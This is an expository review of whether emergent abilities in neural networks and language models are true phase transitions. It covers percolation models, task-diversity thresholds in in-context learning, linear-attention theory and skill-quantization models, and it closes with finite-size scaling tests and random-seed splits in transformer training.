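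### A formal language with a hidden graph

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as people and objects, and 18,000 properties. The entities and properties are divided into ten classes. A sentence may describe an entity only with properties from the entity's class, and the training sentences pair each entity with a random 15 percent of those properties. Every batch was new, so the training curves also show how performance changes with the amount of training data.

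The transformer learned to write grammatical sentences in about 100 iterations. After about 1,000, it abruptly learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Its accuracy in choosing descriptions stayed close to 10 percent, the level expected from picking a class at random, and began to improve later. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing the pairs it had seen would have given at most 20 percent accuracy. The model reached 30 to 35 percent, so it must have accepted some pairs it had never seen.

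The model could do this by following chains of shared properties. If sentences describe both a lawyer and a doctor as tall, and the doctor also as tired, then a lawyer can probably be tired too. Lubana and colleagues represent this as a graph with a link between every entity and property that have occurred together. Training adds links, and the model can in principle infer any pair that a path connects.

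### The percolation threshold

Percolation theory studies how random links join separate clusters into one that spans much of the graph. Suppose each possible link is present with probability p, and write E and K for the numbers of entities and properties. An entity then has about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE other entities. Two steps along the graph therefore multiply the number of entities reached by p²EK. If this factor is below 1, the chains soon die out. If it is above 1, they can spread through the graph. The threshold is

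p = 1/√(EK),

which corresponds to √(EK) links. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 links. Dividing the graph into ten equal classes doesn't change the total.

The order parameter is the share of the graph in the largest cluster. In the limit of infinitely many entities and properties, this share is zero below the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance above it. Percolation is therefore a continuous transition, here with a critical exponent of 1. In a very large graph with 20 properties per entity, the largest cluster contains about 3 percent of the entities when the graph is 1 percent above the threshold, and about 6 percent when it is 2 percent above.

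The model's accuracy should rise even more gradually at first. A path connects an entity to a property only if both belong to the same cluster, so the share of pairs that a perfect reasoner could infer grows as the square of the distance from the threshold. That share is about 0.02 percent at 1 percent above the threshold, 0.09 percent at 2 percent above it, and a third at twice the threshold.

### Predicted and measured exponents

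If the number of links grows in proportion to training time, the ability should appear after a number of iterations proportional to √(EK). Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800, so the ability should take 1.6 times as many iterations to appear with the most properties as with the fewest. A model that had to memorize each pair separately would take 2.6 times as many, because each pair appears less often.

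They tested this by dividing the number of iterations by different powers of K and checking which powers made the curves line up. The table gives the best powers.

| Ability | Entities | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent | Delay over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing valid descriptions | 900 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Choosing valid descriptions | 1,800 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 900 | none | 1.5 | 4.2 |
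| Unscrambling descriptive sentences | 1,800 | none | 2.0 | 6.9 |

In the unscrambling task, the model must put shuffled words back in order. Fitting the onset of this ability directly gave an exponent of 1.4 instead of 1.5. Lubana and colleagues cannot explain these exponents but suspect that unscrambling depends on other mechanisms that the model must also learn. The percolation threshold thus accounts for the ability it was designed to describe, but not for a second one that uses the same knowledge.

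The location of the onset fits less well than the exponent. Each batch had 128 sentences, and about a quarter of them described an entity, so the model saw about 32 descriptions per iteration. It would have passed 4,000 links at around iteration 130, but the measured onset lies between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations. By then, the largest cluster in each class includes most of its entities and properties.

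One possible reason is that a model needs to see a pair several times before it learns the link. Lubana and colleagues assume it needs at least four sightings when they estimate what memorization could achieve. Requiring four sightings moves the threshold to about iteration 7,300, which is in the right range. But it also raises the predicted exponent from 0.5 to about 0.85, because the chance of seeing a pair four times depends steeply on how often the pair occurs.

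The model may also be unable to follow long chains. The analogy with percolation is exact only for chains of any length, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, and their transformer had just two layers. If it could follow only chains of three links, like the one from the lawyer to "tired", it could infer a share of roughly

1 − e^(−p³EK)

of the pairs in a class, where E and K now count that class alone. The onset would then come near iteration 1,000, with an exponent of about 0.64. However, there would no longer be a phase transition. To go from 10 to 90 percent of the pairs, p would have to rise by a factor of 2.8 in a graph of any size, which makes this a crossover.

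Over the tested range, exponents of 0.5 and 0.64 correspond to delays by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. Distinguishing them would require a wider range or very precise onsets, and for one measure of valid descriptions the best exponent was between 0.5 and 1. The experiments are better evidence that the transformer doesn't memorize each pair separately than that its ability has a singularity. The singularity is in the graph of the training data, and a learner with limited reasoning may pass it without visible change.

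### A threshold in the number of training tasks

In-context learning also depends on the variety of the training data. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies it with linear regression in eight dimensions. A task is a list of eight numbers, w, and each example pairs an input x with the answer w·x plus noise. The transformer reads up to 16 examples of one task and predicts the next answer without changing its weights. During training, the tasks come from a fixed list of M, but the examples are always new.

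Two ideal methods served as references. The memorizer averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. It has the lowest possible error on the training tasks but does poorly on new ones unless M is very large. The generalist uses ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights and is optimal when the entries of w are drawn from a normal distribution.

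With few tasks, the transformer's performance matched the memorizer's. Above about 64 tasks, it did better than the memorizer on new tasks but had a slightly higher error rate on the training tasks. To look for a threshold, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of examples per task for each number of tasks. More training brought the transformer closer to the memorizer with up to 16,384 tasks, and closer to the generalist with 32,768 or more.

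The size variable is the amount of training data, and the relevant limit is infinitely many examples per task. The order parameter is the average squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of the generalist. The result resembles the crossing of Binder curves, because changing the size has opposite effects on the two sides of the threshold. Increasing the batch size gave the same threshold as increasing the number of steps, to within the factor of two between tested values. The experiment doesn't show whether the order parameter would jump at the threshold or vanish continuously.

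In the training curves of a smaller transformer with up to about 1,000 tasks, the difference from the generalist first fell and then rose again, as if the network learned a general method before it memorized the list. The time at which the rise began grew with the number of tasks M as M^0.47. With more than 1,000 tasks, the difference kept falling for all 2 million steps, past the point where this power law predicts a rise. This makes it less likely that the threshold appears only because training stopped too early, although the difference could still rise later.

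The memorizer has the lowest training error for every finite M, so this threshold can't come from the optimal solution. Something must keep the transformer from reaching that solution, such as its limited capacity, weight decay or the path that training takes. As one would expect from this, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, and larger networks, which can memorize more, had a higher one. The smaller transformer's threshold was about 2,900 tasks.

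### Deriving a task threshold for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition in the same kind of regression problem. They simplified the transformer until its prediction for a new input x was, apart from one small term,

x · Γ · (d/ℓ)(y₁x₁ + … + y_ℓx_ℓ),

where d is the dimension, ℓ the number of examples in the context and Γ a d × d matrix of trainable weights. The sum is a rough estimate of w, and Γ corrects it. Because the prediction is linear in Γ, training is itself a ridge regression with a single best solution. Local minima and slow training therefore can't cause the transition.

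In the limit, d goes to infinity, the number of training tasks k and the context length ℓ grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences n grows as d², like the number of weights in Γ. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with about 100 dimensions agree with the results.

For an order parameter, Lu and colleagues subtract the error on training tasks from the error on new tasks. If the contexts are very long and the training sequences very numerous compared with the dimension, this gap approaches

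(1 − k/d) · (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for k < d,

and 0 for k > d. Here ρ is the variance of the noise and c is the ratio of n/d² to ℓ/d. With little noise and half as many tasks as dimensions, the gap is about 0.5, or half the variance of the answers. It falls linearly to zero at k = d, so this is a continuous transition with an exponent of 1.

As in Levi and colleagues' linear regression, the kink reflects the number of unseen directions. With k < d training tasks, an average share 1 − k/d of a new task's variance lies in directions that Γ's training tasks did not cover. This count again holds in any number of dimensions, so the kink comes mainly from the long contexts and plentiful data. With shorter contexts, the gap is a smooth function of k/d that shrinks roughly as d/k once there are many tasks.

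Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary nonlinear transformers with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gaps for all three fell along similar curves when plotted against k/d and approached zero somewhat below k/d = 1, which supports k/d as the control parameter. But the contexts were only as long as the dimension, and at that length even the linear theory predicts a smooth curve. The curves also overlapped, so the drop did not get narrower as the dimension increased.

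Although Lu and colleagues connect their result to that of Raventós and colleagues, the two thresholds are far apart. In eight dimensions, the kink would be at eight tasks, compared with more than 16,000 in the transformer experiment. This is probably because linear attention in eight dimensions has only 64 numbers in its main matrix and can't store a long list of tasks. The transformer had more than a million weights and could imitate the memorizer far beyond eight tasks. The linear model reaches its threshold when the training tasks cover all directions, whereas the transformer's threshold seems to be the number of tasks at which it stops memorizing them.

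The memorizer has no comparable threshold. To do well on new tasks, it needs a training task close to each of them, and Lu and colleagues explain that the number of training tasks this requires is exponential in d.

### From position to meaning

The solvable attention model of Cui and colleagues has a different type of transition. An attention layer replaces each word of a sentence with a weighted mixture of all the words. The weights can depend on the words' positions or on their meanings. For example, a layer could always attend to the previous word, or to a word on the same subject.

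Each word in the model is a random list of d numbers added to a fixed list for its position. A teacher mixes the words partly by position and partly by meaning, and a single attention layer with trainable weights Q learns from n of the teacher's examples. Cui and colleagues let n and d go to infinity at a fixed ratio while keeping sentence length fixed. They could then describe the lowest points of the training loss, including a weight-decay penalty, with a few order parameters. These include m, the overlap between Q and the position lists, and θ, the overlap between Q and the weights that the teacher uses to compare meanings.

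The training loss has two competing minima, one for a layer that attends by position and one for a layer that attends by meaning. With little data, the positional minimum is lower. At a critical value of n/d, which depends on how much the teacher relies on position, the semantic minimum becomes lower. The best solution then jumps from one to the other, as a magnet's magnetization does when the applied field changes sign, so the transition is first-order. With enough data, the attention layer also outperforms a linear model that can use only positions.

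The switch is predictable only in the limit of large d. In a small system, one random training set might favour meaning at a value of n/d where another still favours position. As d grows, these differences average out, and the switch occurs at the same ratio for nearly all training sets.

The calculation locates the best solution, but gradient descent may not find it. As with message passing in the binary perceptron, a layer that starts near the positional minimum could stay there after the semantic minimum becomes lower, and so switch only with more data than the theory predicts.

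### Skills that arrive one by one

None of these derivations shows that a sudden new ability requires a collective effect. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which it learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the kth skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and a network with room for N skills learns the N most frequent ones. The remaining loss is then proportional to N^(−a). With a = 0.5, a network four times as large has half the loss. The total loss falls smoothly even though each skill is either present or absent.

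Michaud and colleagues illustrated this with many parity tasks at once. Part of the input names the task, and the answer is the parity of a few bits that differ from task to task. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues used the same problem in *An Exactly Solvable Model for Emergence and Scaling Laws* (2024), and derived how each skill grows. In their model, the strength R of a skill with frequency p obeys

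dR/dt = 2p·R·(S − R),

where S is its full strength and the learning rate is 1. This is the equation that Saxe and colleagues found for one mode of a deep linear network, slowed down by the factor p. A rare skill appears later, and its rise takes longer in the same proportion. Other skills don't appear in the equation, so adding more of them doesn't sharpen the rise.

The dependence on data is just as simple. In the basic version of the model, one example is enough to learn a skill. After D examples, the network has therefore learned it with probability

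1 − (1 − p)^D.

If a model learns a skill from a single relevant example, and such examples occur once in 1,000, the probability that it has learned the skill is 10 percent after 105 training examples and 90 percent after 2,300. For a skill that occurs once in a million, both numbers are 1,000 times as large. Their ratio is still 22, so the change does not sharpen as skills get rarer, which makes it a crossover. If a skill took 100 relevant examples to learn, the ratio would be only 1.3, because random differences in the count matter less. A skill that needs many examples could therefore appear very abruptly without interacting with any other skill.

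Nam and colleagues compared their model with a two-layer network that learned the parity tasks. With one fitted constant, the model reproduced the S-shaped rise of several skills as training time, data or network size increased. The agreement supports treating these skills as independent, although the parity tasks were designed to have nothing in common. In the basic model, size has the sharpest effect, because adding one unit can take a skill from absent to fully present. But this step follows from the assumption that each unit holds one skill, and it is equally sharp in a tiny network.

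The time at which an ability appears can also follow a power law without percolation. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a toy model and small transformers and found that the time they take to learn to attend to a few relevant words follows power laws that depend on the structure of the task. A power law for the onset, like the one Lubana and colleagues measured, can therefore occur without a phase transition.

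A better test is to change what else the network learns. In the formal language, one could add properties while keeping the frequency of each pair the same. If the model learned pairs independently, its performance on the original pairs would improve at the same time as before. If the percolation model is right, performance on those pairs would improve earlier, because the new properties create more paths between the old ones.

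### Where the singularity lies

| Model | Limit | Order parameter | Type of change | Location of the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | Infinitely many entities and properties, chains of any length | Share of the graph in the largest cluster | Continuous | Training data |
| Raventós and colleagues | Infinitely many examples per task | Difference from ridge regression | Undetermined | Training dynamics or limited capacity, if there is one |
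| Lu and colleagues | Infinite dimension, tasks and data, with long contexts | Gap in error between new and training tasks | Continuous | Optimal solution |
| Cui and colleagues | Infinite dimension and data at a fixed ratio | Overlaps with positions and meanings | First-order | Optimal solution |
| Nam and colleagues | None needed | Strength of one skill | Crossover in time and data, built-in step in size | None from a collective effect |

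Where a threshold arises determines what could move it. In the percolation model, no training method can infer a pair from the data before a path connects its two items, though a weak learner may need many more links. In the attention model, a better optimizer doesn't change the critical amount of data, but it may help a network reach the semantic minimum once that minimum is the lower one. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in transformers depends on the network and its training, and changing the weight decay is enough to move it.

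Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities by comparing smaller models with larger ones. The transitions derived by Lubana, Lu, Cui and their colleagues instead occur as the amount or variety of data grows. Larger language models usually train on more data, so such a transition could show up in a comparison across model sizes. The added data would then explain the transition, and a small model trained on enough data might show the same ability.

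## Evidence from language models of different sizes

Three-digit addition is the standard example of an emergent ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. Accuracy was 8 percent at 13 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. Comparisons like this made "phase transition" a common term for the abilities language models gain with scale, but they have the structural problem mentioned earlier, that model size is both the control parameter and the size of the system.

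### Where the claim came from

Wei and colleagues' general idea of emergence, adapted from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, is that quantitative changes in a system lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. For the term "phase transition", they cited a 1987 paper by Huberman and Hogg. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Huberman and Hogg studied search programs that have sharp thresholds between solvable and unsolvable problems as a control parameter varies. Wei and colleagues applied the term to changes in behaviour as scale increases.

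The addition results look abrupt partly because the model-size axis is usually logarithmic. Accuracy rose about 1 percentage point per billion parameters between 6 and 13 billion parameters, but only 0.44 points per billion between 13 and 175 billion, so the curve flattens on a linear axis. A true jump would appear on both linear and logarithmic axes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes a significant jump between the two largest models, but there was no model of intermediate size, so the shape of the rise between them is unknown.

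The scoring rule can also create an apparent jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly under all-or-nothing scoring improve smoothly when measured by token probabilities. A smooth curve removes one reason to suspect a phase transition but doesn't rule one out, because every finite system changes smoothly. A jump that remains after the metric is changed doesn't establish a phase transition either.

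### Scale in two roles

The locked spins described earlier have a first-order transition at h = 0 in the limit of large N, but plotting their magnetization, tanh(Nh), against size does not reveal it. If the field h stays at 0.01 while N grows, the magnetization rises from 0.1 at N = 10 to 0.9 at N = 147. At a field of 0.001, it makes the same rise between N = 100 and N = 1,470. Both rises span a factor of 15 in size, so they look identical on a logarithmic axis, and their position depends only on the chosen field. Conversely, in the model of Nam and colleagues, one extra unit can take a skill from absent to fully present without any collective effect.

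Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent, but concedes that physical transitions depend on parameters such as temperature. Such a transition requires a huge number of interacting parts, but that number doesn't drive it. Havlík adds that if people had only ever built large models, they would have seen the same abilities without being able to define them by scale.

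*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) models emergent abilities as a thermodynamic transition that occurs as a network's width, depth or parameter count grows. It appeals to the Gardner capacity, the number of random examples per weight that a network can store. For a perceptron with continuous weights, the capacity is two examples per weight, the same threshold as in the classifier of Beck and colleagues. With 200 random examples, the chance that a perceptron can fit them all rises from 10 to 90 percent as its number of weights increases from about 91 to 109. With 20,000 examples, the same rise occurs between about 9,910 and 10,090 weights, a range one-tenth as wide relative to the number of weights. The system's size is then the number of examples, and the control parameter is a separate quantity, the number of weights per example.

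If an ability depended on capacity in this way, accuracy plotted against model size should rise more steeply for larger bodies of knowledge. Wei and colleagues' comparisons can't show this because each curve is for a single task. They also note that many families of models use the same number of training examples at every size. In such a family, the number of examples per parameter falls as model size increases.

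### Objections from complexity science

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) raise three objections to comparing jumps in ability to physical phase transitions. First, it is unclear whether abilities have distinct phases, or whether the jumps would still appear under other metrics. Second, temperature is a single number, but "scale" stands for an enormous body of interdependent text, the changing parameters of a network, or both. Third, a jump in accuracy doesn't show that the network has reorganized internally in a way that permits a simpler description of it.

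Defenders can reasonably reply that physical phase transitions also depend on several variables. Whether water freezes depends on pressure and salt as well as temperature, so the boundary between water and ice is a surface in a space of several variables, and any path that crosses it meets a transition. Similarly, a family of models built by one recipe could trace a path through the space of possible models, and different families would then cross a boundary at different sizes. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, DeepMind's Gopher models rose well above chance at 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla models at 70 billion, although the two took similar amounts of compute to train. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables.

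This reply makes a transition possible but isn't evidence of one. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 models from 16 families and claims that the relationship between truthfulness and reasoning scores changes sharply with model size. In most families, higher reasoning scores go with lower truthfulness scores among small models and with higher ones among larger models. The size at which the relationship reverses ranges from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters. But the formula Amin fits to the relationship is linear in the logarithm of model size, so it has no singularity at the size where the relationship reverses.

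Krakauer and colleagues have a deeper worry about training data, which a surface in parameter space doesn't address. Training adjusts every part of a network to fit knowledge already in the text. A computer program may also fail until its last component is in place and then suddenly work, but they don't count that as emergence.

They accept some candidates for internal reorganization. In one, the spectrum of an image-recognition network's weights changed from exponential to scale-free at the point where test loss peaked before falling again. There is now evidence from language models too. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes internal representations by two numbers: how well they distinguish one document from another, and how many directions they vary in within a document. In eight trained models from five families, the representations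 moved into the same small region as text passed through the layers. In most untrained networks, they drifted away from it. In one model, Pythia-1.4B, the share of deep-layer states in this region jumped from almost zero to a large majority between training steps 256 and 512.

Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, with the training step as the control parameter. Their result is evidence of reorganization during training, not with scale. The two steps are neighbouring checkpoints, so the change could have been abrupt or spread over half of the training up to step 512. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares scales and reports that the geometry of reasoning reorganizes with scale in some domains, but not in mathematics.

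A defender could also give up the comparison with phase transitions and keep the word "emergent". In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts lack. McKenzie considers it an open question whether discontinuities are necessary or sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues don't require an abrupt change either. Under either account, an ability could be emergent even if it improved smoothly with scale.

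### A reported threshold near 7 billion parameters

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, make a more specific claim. The O(N) model is a magnet whose spins are arrows in N dimensions instead of simply pointing up or down. Sun and Haghighat treat each token as a spin and strong attention between two tokens as a link between neighbours. For a text of L tokens with vectors t₁, …, t_L, they define the energy as

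E = (1/L)·(sum of tᵢ·tⱼ over all i and j).

This sum equals the squared length of the vectors' sum, so it can't be negative. But the measured energies are negative, so the formula seems to be missing a minus sign. With that sign, a text has low energy if its token vectors point in similar directions. The formula doesn't contain attention weights, so we can learn little from it about which tokens interact.

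Sun and Haghighat had six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, continue passages from Wikipedia for 1,024 tokens at various sampling temperatures, which control how random the text is. In all six, the energy rose until a temperature of about 1.2, where the text became nonsense. Above that, the energy fell again in the three models with up to 3 billion parameters but stayed high in the three with 7 billion or more. They call this difference "a phase transition of a phase transition" and take it as a sign that only large models recognize their own output as nonsense.

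The evidence for the threshold comes from comparing three smaller models with three larger ones. Parameter count again serves as both the control parameter and the system size. The Qwen2.5 models also differ in design on either side of the threshold. Those with up to 3 billion parameters use one matrix both to read tokens and to predict them, while the larger ones use two. Since the energy is calculated from token vectors, this difference could explain the threshold without any new ability. Comparing models of several sizes with the same design would test this.

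The link to the O(N) model is also loose. Sun and Haghighat fit an exponent to the energy just below the transition temperature and convert it into a number of spatial dimensions, getting six values between 5.9 and 7.3. The theory they rely on describes an unusual critical point slightly below six dimensions, but four of the values are above six.

### Vocabulary statistics in a small transformer

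Abrupt changes in small models would show that large scale isn't necessary for them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* looked for such a change in a network with 3.6 million parameters, trained to generate Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. In five runs, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped curve. The number of different misspelled words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell, while the training loss curve stayed smooth.

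The study's main order parameter is the index of dispersion D, which is the variance of a count divided by its mean. The counts are the numbers of correct and incorrect words in windows of 21 words, and the scatter of the two counts changed in opposite directions.

The same pattern would appear if each word were correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window would then have mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), so D would be 1 − q. For incorrect words, D would be q. As the model improved from q = 0.1 to q = 0.9, D would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rise from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. The order parameter may therefore measure little more than the share of correct words. In the study, however, D for correct words briefly returned towards 1 around epochs 230 to 250, which a steadily rising q would not explain.

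The experiment used training time as the control variable and tested one model size, so its results have the same limits as other single training curves.

### Runs that split into two groups

Most comparisons across scale train one model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 transformers at each size, each with a different random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common accuracy jumped, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

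Random variation between training runs could by itself produce many apparent jumps. Suppose five model sizes have success probabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. If researchers train one model at each size, they have a 57 percent chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, at a size that depends partly on luck. Zhao and colleagues found this effect in practice, with performance rising suddenly with scale for some seeds and in a nearly straight line for others.

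The split also counts against the objection that abilities have no distinct phases. Accuracy scoring doesn't explain it, because the two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10 percent, one group still failed and another reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 runs scored around or above that level. The loss on MMLU answers also split into groups, while the general training loss had a single peak across runs.

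A first-order transition would also produce two groups of outcomes at the same setting, but they can occur without one. A single spin in a field always points either up or down, yet the probability of "up" rises smoothly with the field, and a system with one spin can't have a phase transition. Coexistence of phases can be distinguished by how the groups change with system size. In a block of N locked spins, both directions have a probability of at least 10 percent only over a range of 2.2/N in the field, so in a large system the two phases coexist in equilibrium only very close to the transition.

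Zhao and colleagues' results don't show such narrowing, and one of their tasks suggests the opposite. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, wrong rule based on word order, while other training sentences favoured one rule or the other. Runs split between the two rules when 10 percent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, and still did at 90 and 100 percent. Coexistence in equilibrium would not persist over such a wide range. More likely, both rules are stable outcomes of training, and the random starting weights or the order of the data determines which one a run reaches.

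Metastable states would still be possible. A run could be stuck with the less favourable rule, as supercooled water is stuck as a liquid. One could test this by starting networks from each of the two solutions, training them further with different amounts of noise, and measuring how often they switch. If the average time before a switch grew exponentially with network size, that would be evidence of a collective barrier. Without such a test, ordinary chance variation between runs is the simpler explanation.

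In the grammar task, runs split into two groups more clearly when the network was deeper. With three layers, accuracy had a single peak around 70 percent, whereas with six layers most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero. Below the critical temperature, the distribution of a magnet's magnetization also changes from one broad peak to two sharp ones as the magnet gets larger. But two depths are too few to establish a trend, and greater depth may simply let a network apply a rule consistently. In the addition task, the split appeared abruptly at three layers or two attention heads, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity the task requires. Layers and heads can only be added in whole numbers, so this step would be abrupt even without a large-scale collective effect.

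### Transitions in generated text

Some studies do report a genuine finite-size test on language models, but the system they test is the generated text. A model assigns a probability p to each possible next token and then samples with weights proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the sampling temperature. A higher T makes the choice more random. Changing T doesn't alter the network's parameters, so it doesn't affect what the model has learned.

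Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, generated texts with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and labelled each word by its part of speech. They used the text length N as the size variable and the sampling temperature T as the control parameter. They measured N times the variance of the share of proper nouns, which has the same form as a magnet's susceptibility. This quantity grows in proportion to N below T ≈ 1 and levels off with increasing N above it. At low temperature, texts get stuck in repetitions, so even long texts differ in their share of proper nouns. At high temperature, the text is incoherent and these differences average out. Near T = 1, correlations between words fall off slowly, as distance to the power −0.2.

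This is much closer to the physicists' standard than a plot of accuracy against parameters, because the size and the control parameter are separate. Nakaishi and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models. The transition also depends on training. At training steps 0 and 16, their measure was almost independent of text length, and at step 128 it suddenly began to grow with length. The network had learned something that makes the transition possible, but this doesn't mean that the learning itself was a phase transition.

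The kind of transition that occurs in the text is less certain. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) studied an artificial language with a known structure and found slowly decaying correlations without an apparent critical temperature, so such correlations are not enough to establish a critical point. In a model of randomly chosen grammars, *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) found a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, in which correlations follow a power law throughout a phase, not only at its edge. The paper mentions emergent abilities as a motivation, but it varies how text is generated.

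### A finite-size test for abilities

As of 2026, no one seems to have published a finite-size test of a large language model ability that separates model size from the control parameter. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) gives the scaling law physicists use, with parameter count as the size and a separate control parameter, but only as a hypothesis. The models it analyses have 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and come from different families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama, so a comparison across sizes would also reflect differences in training data and design. Song and colleagues expect the overlap between their two phases to narrow in deeper networks, which would also be a finite-size effect, but they did not test this.

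In grokking, Bi and colleagues could separate the control parameter from the size because the fraction of data trained on and the modulus are different quantities. The MMLU experiment of Zhao and colleagues also separates them, using the share of MMLU questions as the control parameter and the number of model parameters as the size. At a share of 10 percent, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above chance. The larger model showed a similar split at smaller shares, so its threshold is lower. Two sizes are not enough to show whether the rise in scores also gets sharper as models grow.

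A fuller test would use perhaps five sizes of one design and vary the share of task data finely around each threshold. With 80 runs per setting, the standard error of a success rate near 50 percent is about 6 percentage points, precise enough to locate the middle of the rise. For each size, one would divide the share of data at which 90 percent of runs succeed by the share at which 10 percent do. If this ratio stays the same as models grow, the change is a crossover, even if the threshold moves. If the ratio keeps shrinking towards 1, the change is becoming a step. Longer training runs would have to give the same result, as in the grokking experiments.
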